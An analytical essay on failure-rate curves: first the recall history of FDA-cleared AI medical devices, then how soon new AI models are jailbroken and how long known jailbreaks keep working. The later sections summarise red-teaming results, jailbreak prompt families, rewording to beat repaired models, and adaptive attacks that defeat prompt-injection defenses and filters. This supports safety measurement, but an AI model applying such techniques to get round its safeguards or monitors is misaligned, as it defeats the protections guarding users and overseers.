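Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often doesn't require testing it on patients. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial and is the route for high-risk devices such as pacemakers.

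A recall removes or corrects a device that is defective or may endanger health. The correction can be a software patch, so a recalled device often stays in use. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US government's audit office, covers 3,934 recalls over five years. Manufacturers started all of them and found the problem themselves in 96% of cases.

The recall date is therefore when a company acted, which can be long after the first failure. In one of GAO's examples, an FDA inspector discovered in 2023 that a company's warming blankets had burned patients, but the company didn't recall them until December 2024. ProPublica reports that Philips received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before it began a recall.

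Many failures also never lead to a recall. A company can withdraw a product without a formal recall or fix it in a routine update, and a single misread scan would rarely be enough to prompt a recall. When a recall does happen, it comes some time after the failure, so a curve of recalls by device age probably understates how early failures begin.

### Why 43.4% is not enough

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events, and 79 of those events (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance. Lee and colleagues say this is about double the figure for all 510(k) devices.

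That doesn't establish infant mortality, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Suppose 500 devices have been on sale for one year and another 500 for three years, all with the same constant recall rate. Together they have 2,000 device-years of exposure, 1,000 of them in the first year of sale, so half of the recalls would come in the first year.

Many devices on the real list were also new. The list had 691 devices in July 2023 (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*) and 950 about a year later. Roughly a quarter of the devices had therefore been available for less than 16 months when Lee and colleagues checked them. If the devices from before 2021 had been on the market for six years on average, which is a plausible assumption, about 25% of recalls would fall in a device's first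 year at a constant recall rate.

Lee and colleagues cite Dubin and colleagues for the comparison with all 510(k) devices. Dubin and colleagues followed devices for about seven years on average. If recalls occurred at a constant rate over that period, only about 14% would fall in the first year. The difference in follow-up could therefore account for nearly all of the doubling.

Short follow-up also makes AI devices look safer overall. Manufacturers had recalled 6.3% of them. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate, 11.1%, among 48,376 devices of all kinds, but half of those devices had at least 9.6 years of follow-up.

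The observed 43.4% is still well above 25%, but the 182 events are far from independent. Lee and colleagues count every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one problem can produce several events. Recalled devices averaged 3.0 events each, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If each device's events came close together, the variance would be about nine times that of independent events, and the 95% range around 43.4% would run from about 22% to 65%, which is just about compatible with a constant rate.

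### The rate of first recalls

Lee and colleagues counted only each device's first recall, which avoids the clustering, and used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which accounts for devices with short records. They found that 96.6% of devices were still free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The hazard in years two and three was therefore (96.6 − 93.5)/96.6/2, or 1.6% a year.

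| Time since clearance | Recall-free at start | Recall-free at end | First recalls per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Years 2–3 | 96.6% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Years 4–5 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 0.9% |

The rate falls by almost three quarters, and a Weibull curve with β of about 0.6 fits it well. This decline is much better evidence of infant mortality than the 43.4%. About 30 devices had their first recall in year one, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop after that year. The rate for years four and five is less certain because it probably depends on fewer than ten recalls.

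Dubin and colleagues estimated that 12.6% of all 510(k) devices are recalled within nine years, an average of 1.5% a year. The recall rate for AI devices starts at more than twice that average and later falls below it.

Lee and colleagues' curve also drops late, from about 91% of devices recall-free at nine years to 81% at fifteen. This resembles the wear-out end of a bathtub curve, but so few AI devices are that old that one or two recalls could have caused the drop.

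A more serious problem is that the age groups contain different devices. Only devices cleared before late 2021 could count toward the rate for years four and five, while the first-year rate also includes the many cleared since. If recent devices are worse, the recall rate would appear to fall with age even if each device's risk stayed constant. Tracking the devices cleared in a single year for five years would show whether their recall rate falls with age.

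### A second analysis finds a flat rate

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 43 of the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 had been recalled, with a median time from approval to recall of 1.2 years. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same 43 recalls, so its median of 458 days is not independent evidence. Like the 43.4%, the median leaves out recalls that haven't happened yet, which could raise it.

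Ren and colleagues also fitted a Weibull hazard, using the data to estimate whether it rose or fell. For a typical scanner-type device with a clinical study and no reported problems, they estimate the chance of a recall at 0.31% by 30 days, 0.93% by 90 days, 1.84% by 180 days and 3.69% by 365 days. The risk grows almost exactly in proportion to time, so β is close to 1 and the hazard is nearly constant. With a β of 0.6, the one-year risk would be about 4.5 times the 30-day risk instead of 12 times.

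This is compatible with the falling rate in Lee and colleagues' data. Ren and colleagues' model adjusts for more than 30 device characteristics, so it estimates the hazard for devices of a given type. Even if each type's hazard is constant, the rate for the whole group can fall as the riskier devices are recalled and leave the group. But with only 43 recalls, the shape of the hazard over time is uncertain. The 95% range for the one-year risk is 1.15% to 12.67%.

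### Weeding out, repair or fading scrutiny

AI medical devices are different products, so weeding out the riskier ones can lower the recall rate even if no device gets safer. This can't happen among copies of one model. Suppose 6% of devices have a constant recall rate of 0.67 a year and the other 94% have a constant rate of 0.005. Then 96.6%, 93.4% and 91.9% of devices would be recall-free at one, three and five years, almost exactly what Lee and colleagues found.

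That example requires the bad products to be more than 100 times as likely to be recalled as the good ones. The known differences are far smaller. Ren and colleagues found that devices combining software and hardware had 4.45 times the recall hazard of software alone. With a difference of that size, removing the riskier devices through earlier recalls would lower the overall recall rate only from about 3.5% to 3.1% a year over five years.

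Weak clinical evidence may also help identify the devices most likely to be recalled. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, 2.6% of those with one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents didn't say whether there had been a study. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues found that the hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high when this information was missing, with a 95% range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. Lee and colleagues found a clearer link, with 2.8 times the odds of a recall for devices that had no reported validation. Ren and colleagues' method shrinks weak effects by design, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. Missing evidence is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify a small group of terrible products.

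Repair is also a plausible explanation. Many recalls are repairs, and companies fix other faults without a recall. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. Lee and colleagues left out updates that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls, so if a company were steadily removing faults, their data could show it only as fewer recalls later.

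A significant change to a 510(k) device, however, requires a new clearance, so the records count the new version as a new device. If the change causes a new rise in failures, that rise would appear in the first-year rate. The old version would continue to age in the records, perhaps with fewer and fewer users.

Scrutiny of a device could fade as hospitals replace it. Dubin and colleagues note that people are more likely to identify problems in devices they use often, so a device that hospitals have largely replaced could go years without a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies could also have more recalls if they have more customers to report faults.

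Use of a newly cleared device probably rises at first, because hospitals take time to buy and install it. If so, the first-year recall rate per scan is even higher than the calendar figures suggest. None of these studies has data on how many scans or patients each device handled, so they can't show whether recalls fall because scrutiny fades or because the devices improve.

### Repeated recalls and hardware faults

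Repeated recalls are the best evidence for a small group of bad products. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls among 40 devices. Five devices accounted for more than half of the total, while 25 had only one recall each. One device had 27, for problems that included software underestimating a dose. The most-recalled products may also be the most complex or the most widely used, so many recalls don't prove that a product was badly made.

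Repeated recalls also show that faulty devices are not all weeded out, because a recalled scanner may return to use and fail again. In Dubin and colleagues' larger sample, 32% of recalled 510(k) devices had more than one recall. A hospital that chooses an older product with no recalls may well benefit from the falling first-recall rate, but that rate gives little information about recalled products still in use.

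Hardware accounts for a large part of the pattern. Devices that combine software with hardware made up 26.5% of Windecker and colleagues' list but 67.4% of the recalled devices. Of these combined devices, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Lin and colleagues' data also include faults clearly unrelated to AI, such as grease that caused marks on head scans, a faulty lock that prevented scanning, and a probe handle that could crack.

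Lin and colleagues attribute 75% of recalls to software issues. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), Chen, Teng and colleagues examined the causes that manufacturers gave for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42% and device design for 8%, while 23% were still under investigation. Software changes accounted for only seven recalls (4%), so there is little sign here that updates were a major source.

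Software faults aren't necessarily AI faults either. A program that flips an image or opens the wrong patient's scan may have an ordinary bug, and its AI model may be working correctly. The clearest test would be to plot a recall curve for just the 664 software-only products on Windecker and colleagues' list, counting AI faults separately. But manufacturers had recalled only 14 of those products for faults of any kind, too few to estimate how the recall rate changes from year to year.

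## How soon is a new model jailbroken, and do new jailbreaks become rarer?

People have reported jailbreaks of several major AI models within days of release, and government testers jailbroke at least one before it came out. Experts now need hours rather than minutes to jailbreak the best-protected models, but that compares newer models with older ones. There is very little evidence on whether new jailbreaks of the same model become rarer as it ages.

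### The first jailbreak

The table lists four releases with a reasonably clear record. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a range of prohibited requests.

| Model | Launch | First reported jailbreak | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Claims from at least three groups, exact delay unclear | Finders' claims only |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | Universal, after six hours of work, probably before launch | Yes, by the UK AI Security Institute |
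| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | A hacker's claim, within about three days | No, Anthropic disputes it |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Amazon researchers' report, within three days | Yes, by Anthropic, as minor |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | Universal, before launch | Yes, by OpenAI |

The launch dates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are the dates of their system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. The list overrepresents models whose jailbreaks made the news, so averaging these delays wouldn't give a typical time to first jailbreak.

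SC Media reported that GPT-5 had been through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. At least three outside groups still claimed to have jailbroken it.

The exact time of the hacker's claim against Fable 5 is unknown, but SecurityWeek covered it in launch week and Anthropic suspended all access on June 12, so the hacker had about three days at most. The Amazon case is better documented. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government knew of their report by June 12 and restricted exports of the model that day, which led to the suspension. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration,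 so the jailbreak gave an attacker little that wasn't already available.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about the same time for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the institute found universal jailbreaks for that model in every round of testing up to launch.

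A jailbreak found before launch is hard to place on a curve that starts at launch. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, so in a sense the released version of GPT-5.6 had not yet been jailbroken on its first day. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best measurements of how hard models are to jailbreak come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. It also compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

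A roughly 40-fold difference is large, but it rests on one search of each model, and search times depend partly on luck. If both models were equally hard to break and jailbreaks were found at random at a constant rate, there would be a 4.7% chance (2/43) that one search took at least 42 times as long as the other. That is only just significant at the usual 5% level, and the institute may have chosen this pair because it showed a clear improvement. The need for a new attack is further evidence that the second model was harder to break.

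Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, gives search times for two other comparisons. Here they are alongside the first:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological requests, same model | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

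Changing the type of request made about as much difference as moving to the later model. A developer may protect its model well against biological misuse but leave other requests much easier to get through, and someone who wants to announce a jailbreak can try those first. Davies describes this pattern, in which a model looks robust in its system card but people on Twitter quickly post toxic output from it.

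Davies attributes the gains mainly to developers' spending on safeguards, such as separate filters and extra training. In a public contest that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

The 2026 search times are no longer than the 2025 record of seven hours for biology. The institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often developed its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours. Both 2026 figures are for cybersecurity requests, though, so they aren't directly comparable with the record. Davies also says that the red team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so search times could stay around six hours even if both sides improved greatly.

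Outside attackers would probably need longer than these testers, who had more access. For GPT-5.6, the testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policy and the filters' decisions as they happened. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave them model variants with some guardrails removed and switched off certain protections so they could test the others separately.

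None of these search times shows how a model's resistance to jailbreaks changes as it ages. The ten-minute and seven-hour times came from different models. Six months after release, the seven-hour model might have taken 20 hours to break because its developer had repaired it, or one hour because people had published better attacks. To find out, the institute would have to attack the same model at launch and again later, using testers equally skilled and equally new to it.

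### The price of a jailbreak

Money is another way to measure search effort. The research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given area. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one:

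| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cybersecurity alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, which the UK institute's testers had jailbroken in hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. The results don't really conflict, because FAR.AI measured the cost of jailbreaking a model with existing techniques and little skill, while the institute's experts could invent new attacks and had privileged access. FAR.AI notes that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

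The leaderboard was designed to compare developers, in response to companies' habit of comparing a new model with their own previous one. FAR.AI criticizes this habit because such a comparison can show improvement without showing that the new model is secure. Running a fixed toolkit on the same model every month could also show the effect of age. A rising price would then mean that repairs were working against the techniques in the toolkit, but not necessarily against others.

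### Lower success rates in newer models

Another common way to measure progress is to run a fixed set of attacks on several generations of models. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 published methods to 60 malicious questions and tried the resulting 660 prompts on eight GPT models and four Llama models. Newer models generally had a lower attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded), most clearly within a family.

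This is good evidence that newer models resist these 11 methods better, but weaker evidence that they resist attack better in general, because their developers could train against the published methods. Like the search times, these results include each model only once, so they can't show whether any model became harder or easier to jailbreak after release.

The scoring method can affect a measured jailbreak rate more than the model does. Huang and colleagues labeled 330 responses by hand and compared several automatic scoring methods on them. Their accuracy figures imply that 73 of the responses, or 22%, were real jailbreaks. One existing method would have counted about 92% as successes and another about 8%, so two studies using those methods could report rates that differ elevenfold for identical models. Huang and colleagues used one method throughout their comparison of model generations,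 so this problem doesn't explain the decline they found.

A model can also resist attacks because it isn't capable enough to follow them. Huang and colleagues found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models because these models lost track of complicated instructions and gave useless answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly the opposite for eight models with public weights. Known attacks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across all eight. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, which implies almost no average increase for the five larger ones if all eight counted equally.

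Three of those larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for. That would help against familiar attacks, but much less against a new one that looks like an ordinary prompt. The benchmark covers only one point in 2026, so it can't show a trend, but keeping its attack set secret should make it harder for developers to train for the test.

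OpenAI's own results show that progress between generations is uneven. The table gives failure rates on two of its tests. One uses requests in the most severe category of biological misuse. The other uses known prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as search results.

| Model | Unsafe answers, severe biology | Failures, injections in search and tool results |
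|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Not reported | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 9.0% |

OpenAI calls the biology result a slight regression. The score doesn't account for the filters used in deployment. On a third test, of jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol.

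### Do finds thin out for a single version?

The testing of GPT-5.6 comes closest to a record of one system being repeatedly attacked and repaired. The UK institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, so there is no sign that they ran out.

Universal jailbreaks may still have become harder to find. If each round lasted 40 hours and testers took six hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, they would find at least one in 99.9% of rounds. If repairs tripled the average to 18 hours, testers would still find one in 89% of rounds. They could therefore succeed in every round even after a large improvement, and OpenAI's account doesn't include the hours spent on each round.

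Four private red-teaming organizations also had access to GPT-5.6 from June 3, more than a month before launch. OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before release, but it doesn't say how many there were or when the testers made them. A steady fall in findings per week would have been good evidence of reliability growth, especially since the testers were probably getting better at attacking the system.

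On June 30, three weeks after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak. But the public had been able to use the model for only about three days of that time, although expert testers were still working on it. Public access returned on July 1, and FAR.AI's results four weeks later also included no universal jailbreak, but its toolkit was not meant to find every kind of attack.

Bug bounties can record the date of each find, but Fable 5's bounty produced only two jailbreaks, so even exact dates would reveal little about whether finds became rarer. A decline in the discovery rate would be statistically significant only if the two finds came, on average, within about the first 110 of the estimated 1,000 search hours. Anthropic's newer program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne could eventually produce a longer record, which would help if it also tracks search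 time.

Public contests attract more attackers, but organizers usually want to compare models. The UK institute's published comparison from the Gray Swan contest gives only an average attack success rate for each model, so it can't show whether successful attacks became rarer as the contest went on.

### Why the first find comes quickly and predicts little

New models are jailbroken quickly in large part because so many people try at once. Suppose a jailbreak takes an average of 500 hours of searching to find, about the rate in Fable 5's bounty, and the public spends 1,000 hours searching on launch day. The chance of at least one find that day is 86%. If a jailbreak takes only 50 hours on average, the chance is practically 100%. Jailbreaks of both models would probably be reported on the first day, even though the second model is ten times easier to break.

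Attackers also reuse existing techniques. The ten-minute jailbreak in the UK institute's comparison was already public, and some of FAR.AI's successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. OpenAI says its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. Ordinary software often has a quiet period after release while attackers learn how it works, but much of what jailbreakers know carries over to the next model.

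The wish for fame probably affects reporting too. The first person to break a new model can expect attention even if the developer disputes the claim, and so has much more reason to announce it than the twentieth. Public reports could therefore decline after launch even if people kept finding jailbreaks at the same rate, and that decline would look just like infant mortality.

Even a perfectly dated first find says little about the rate that follows, because it mostly reflects the easiest weakness. Imagine two models:

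- Model A has one weakness that takes an average of 10 hours to find, and ten others that take 10,000 hours each.
- Model B has 101 weaknesses that take 1,000 hours each.

If people search for all the weaknesses at once, the discovery rates for each weakness add up. Both models have a total rate of 0.101 discoveries an hour, so the first jailbreak takes about 10 hours on average. If each developer then fixes the weakness that people most likely found first, the next jailbreak takes about 1,000 hours for model A and about 10 more for model B. We could therefore tell which developer had nearly solved the problem only from the later jailbreaks.

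## How long does a known jailbreak keep working?

A jailbreak of a hosted model can stop working within days of being reported, or last for most of a year if nobody fixes it. The exact wording usually stops working first, but the trick behind it often survives because attackers can rewrite the prompt to suit the repaired version.

### From report to fix

Repairing a jailbreak takes five steps:

1. Somebody reports it to the developer.
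2. The developer reproduces it, to confirm that it works.
3. Engineers change a filter, retrain the model or fix the product around it.
4. The developer releases the change to users.
5. Somebody retries the attack on the new version, ideally along with variations.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, found that the policies began to cover AI vulnerabilities only after researchers had published on them and real incidents had occurred. The delay was shorter for jailbreaks than for some other attacks. People now report some jailbreaks through the same channels as software flaws. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates vulnerability reports, has published an entry for a ChatGPT jailbreak that OpenAI has since mitigated.

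The few published repair times for AI products are short compared with those for ordinary software.

| Product | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025, two vulnerabilities | Within one business day |
| ChatGPT Agent, August 2025, possible bypass of safeguards | Within two weeks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026, one jailbreak technique | About three weeks |
| Chrome, 2026, reports from outsiders | Median of 36 to 45 days |
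| Many software vendors, 2016 to 2026 | Median of 96 to 119 days, depending on the year |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers at CAISI, a US government center for AI standards, combined the two vulnerabilities into an attack that took over the agent about half the time. The second figure comes from TechIntelPro's *Aurascape Aura Labs Resolves ChatGPT Agent Mode Vulnerability* (2025). Anthropic had suspended public access to Fable 5 for nearly all of the three weeks, so the public couldn't use the jailbreak during the suspension. The figures for ordinary software are from Lbath and colleagues, who also found that Chrome fixed bugs faster when the report credited an AI system, in 16 to 26 days.

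The software figures are medians over many reports, but each AI figure comes from a single case that somebody chose to announce, so it is probably shorter than usual.

Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded by changing its products, enforcing its account rules better and training its filters further. The institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

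The fifth step doesn't always happen. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Repair times also leave out the period before anyone reports the jailbreak, which can be much longer. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identified five prompts that succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

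### The same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested prompts from the 11 main families on three official versions of GPT-3.5, using questions from 13 forbidden areas.

| GPT-3.5 version | Forbidden questions asked plainly | With an average jailbreak prompt | With the best prompt |
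|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Almost nothing changed from March to June. By November about 71% of the prompts had a success rate below 10%. The drop came suddenly with a new version, so a smooth growth curve would describe it badly.

The November model answered plain forbidden questions as often as before (first column), so OpenAI had not made it stricter about the subjects themselves. (The rate is high partly because the forbidden areas include political lobbying and financial advice, and the model often answered questions about these.) The model had become much better at recognizing the jailbreak prompts, and it refused them even when the attached question was "What is 1 + 1?" It now answered forbidden questions less often with the average jailbreak prompt than without one.

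Rewording the prompts partly got around this. It raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, which was still no better than asking plainly. But the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, which matters more than the average because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

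*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; since renamed *JailbreakRadar*) measured more often, retesting attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks with 160 questions. Nearly all the attacks on GPT-3.5 weakened on February 16, 2024, when OpenAI switched the model's general name from its June 2023 version to a newer one. Prompts that people had written and posted online largely stopped working, but three automated methods, which generate or revise prompts, held fairly steady.

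Only two attacks became less effective on GPT-4, and only slightly. OpenAI used the name "GPT-4" for the same version throughout, so this is roughly what we would expect if known jailbreaks last as long as the version does.

### A filter trained once goes out of date

Developers can usually update a separate filter much faster than the model behind it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how often such a filter needs updating. They collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a filter on the first month's prompts. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

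They then retrained the filter every week on the latest prompts, using the filter's own labels instead of new human ones. With the filter set to block 0.1% of ordinary prompts by mistake, weekly retraining cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, and using human labels did no better.

Retraining made little difference, though, when the filter started with only a week of data. The filter is retrained on its own labels, which can reinforce its errors. It caught 95.6% of jailbreaks with monthly retraining and 95.5% without retraining. Both figures allow 0.3% of ordinary prompts to be blocked by mistake.

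The filter would probably do worse against determined attackers than these results suggest. Piet and colleagues drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from just 76 prompts, sampling them according to their votes on a jailbreak site. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter or try to get around it. When they tried two kinds of automated attack that weren't in the data, the retrained filter caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers.

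A second detector caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful requests, so it relies on the prompt's effect rather than its wording. It missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than the retrained filter did.

### Old attacks on 2026 models

Recent models show much the same contrast. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested a new attack and four older ones in May 2026, disclosed the results to developers, and later repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Sol. On one set of 50 requests, the four older attacks never succeeded. The new attack was much less effective than on the earlier models but still sometimes worked. Because the model and its safeguards had both changed, the retest can't show how much of the decline was due to the disclosure.

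OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in the company's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, refused 91.5%. Here too, OpenAI may have trained against the attacks it was testing.

Repairs may cover one subject and leave the others vulnerable. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, using the same expert-guided search. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. Gains can also disappear in the next version, as *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found with Claude Fable 5.1.

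Some jailbreak techniques keep working across several models. *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that researchers jailbroke GPT-5 within a day of its release with a method that had already worked on earlier GPT models, Gemini and Grok 4. A count of prompts would include this as a new jailbreak, even though the technique was old and nobody had fixed it.

### How old attacks can produce a false infant mortality curve

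A test made of old attacks can show a falling failure rate even when the model is no harder to break. Suppose attackers know 100 working jailbreaks at launch, and a researcher saves them as a benchmark. Each monthly update blocks 30% of the jailbreaks that still work, and attackers find 30 new ones every month.

| Months after launch | Benchmark jailbreaks that still work | All known jailbreaks that work |
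|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 100 |
| 3 | 34 | 100 |
| 6 | 12 | 100 |
| 12 | 1 | 100 |

The benchmark measures how long a jailbreak lasts, here 3.3 updates on average, but not how easily people find replacements. The benchmark success rate falls from 100% to 12% in six months, which resembles strong infant mortality, but an attacker who keeps up with new finds still has as many working jailbreaks as on the first day.

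That still matters because many people only copy existing jailbreaks. If the developer blocked 30% every week instead, and attackers kept finding new jailbreaks at the same pace, the number in circulation would settle at about 23. People looking for a ready-made prompt would have fewer to choose from, but a skilled attacker would find the model no harder to break. In Shen and colleagues' data, 79% of the accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, while 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

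Experiments confirm that attacks adapted to a defense can succeed far more often than fixed attacks. Many of these experiments concern prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined a defense that let through 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark, but 96% when the researchers searched for attacks suited to that defense. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapting the attacks raised their success rate against one defense from 15.9% to 80.6%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found attack success rates of up to 50% against defenses that had done well on fixed tests. For jailbreaks, *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a filter that stopped nearly every fixed attack but failed in about one case in three once the attacker could learn from refusals.

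Fixed tests can rank defenses in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods on an open-weight OpenAI model. The method that did better against fixed attacks did worse against adapted ones, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against it and 37.0% of the time against the other method.

Adapted attacks don't always succeed much more often than fixed ones. One defense in the web-agent study was already weak against fixed attacks, letting through 70.4% of them and 74.1% of adapted ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) sometimes recorded lower success for its adaptive attack than for a fixed one, mostly against weak defenses, where a blunt command worked better than a subtle one. Its search for attacks was also limited, so a more persistent attacker might have succeeded more often.

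None of these experiments followed a deployed system as it aged. They show that a falling score on old attacks is poor evidence that the score on new ones is falling, but an adaptive attacker's success rate could still decline over time. OpenAI reports that by the end of the 2025 collaboration, developing a universal jailbreak for its biology safeguards set off many moderation flags. The UK institute's testers were exempt from bans, but an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. Flagging and banning accounts makes it harder to search for a jailbreak, so it should work against new wording too.

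To test for the pattern directly, a researcher would attack the same service every month, once with the attacks saved at launch and once with a fresh search on a fixed budget. If only the saved attacks became less successful, the developer would be blocking known attacks without making the system harder to break. Chu and colleagues, who retested every two weeks, came closest to this test and found roughly that result on GPT-3.5.

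### Hosted models, phones and released weights

How long a jailbreak keeps working also depends on how the fix reaches users. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change a filter once and protect everyone who uses the service.

A fix in the model itself takes longer to reach customers who stay on an older version. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 blocked most of Shen and colleagues' prompts, but the general model name pointed to the June version until February 16, 2024. Programmers who used that name went 102 days without protections that OpenAI had already released in the November version.

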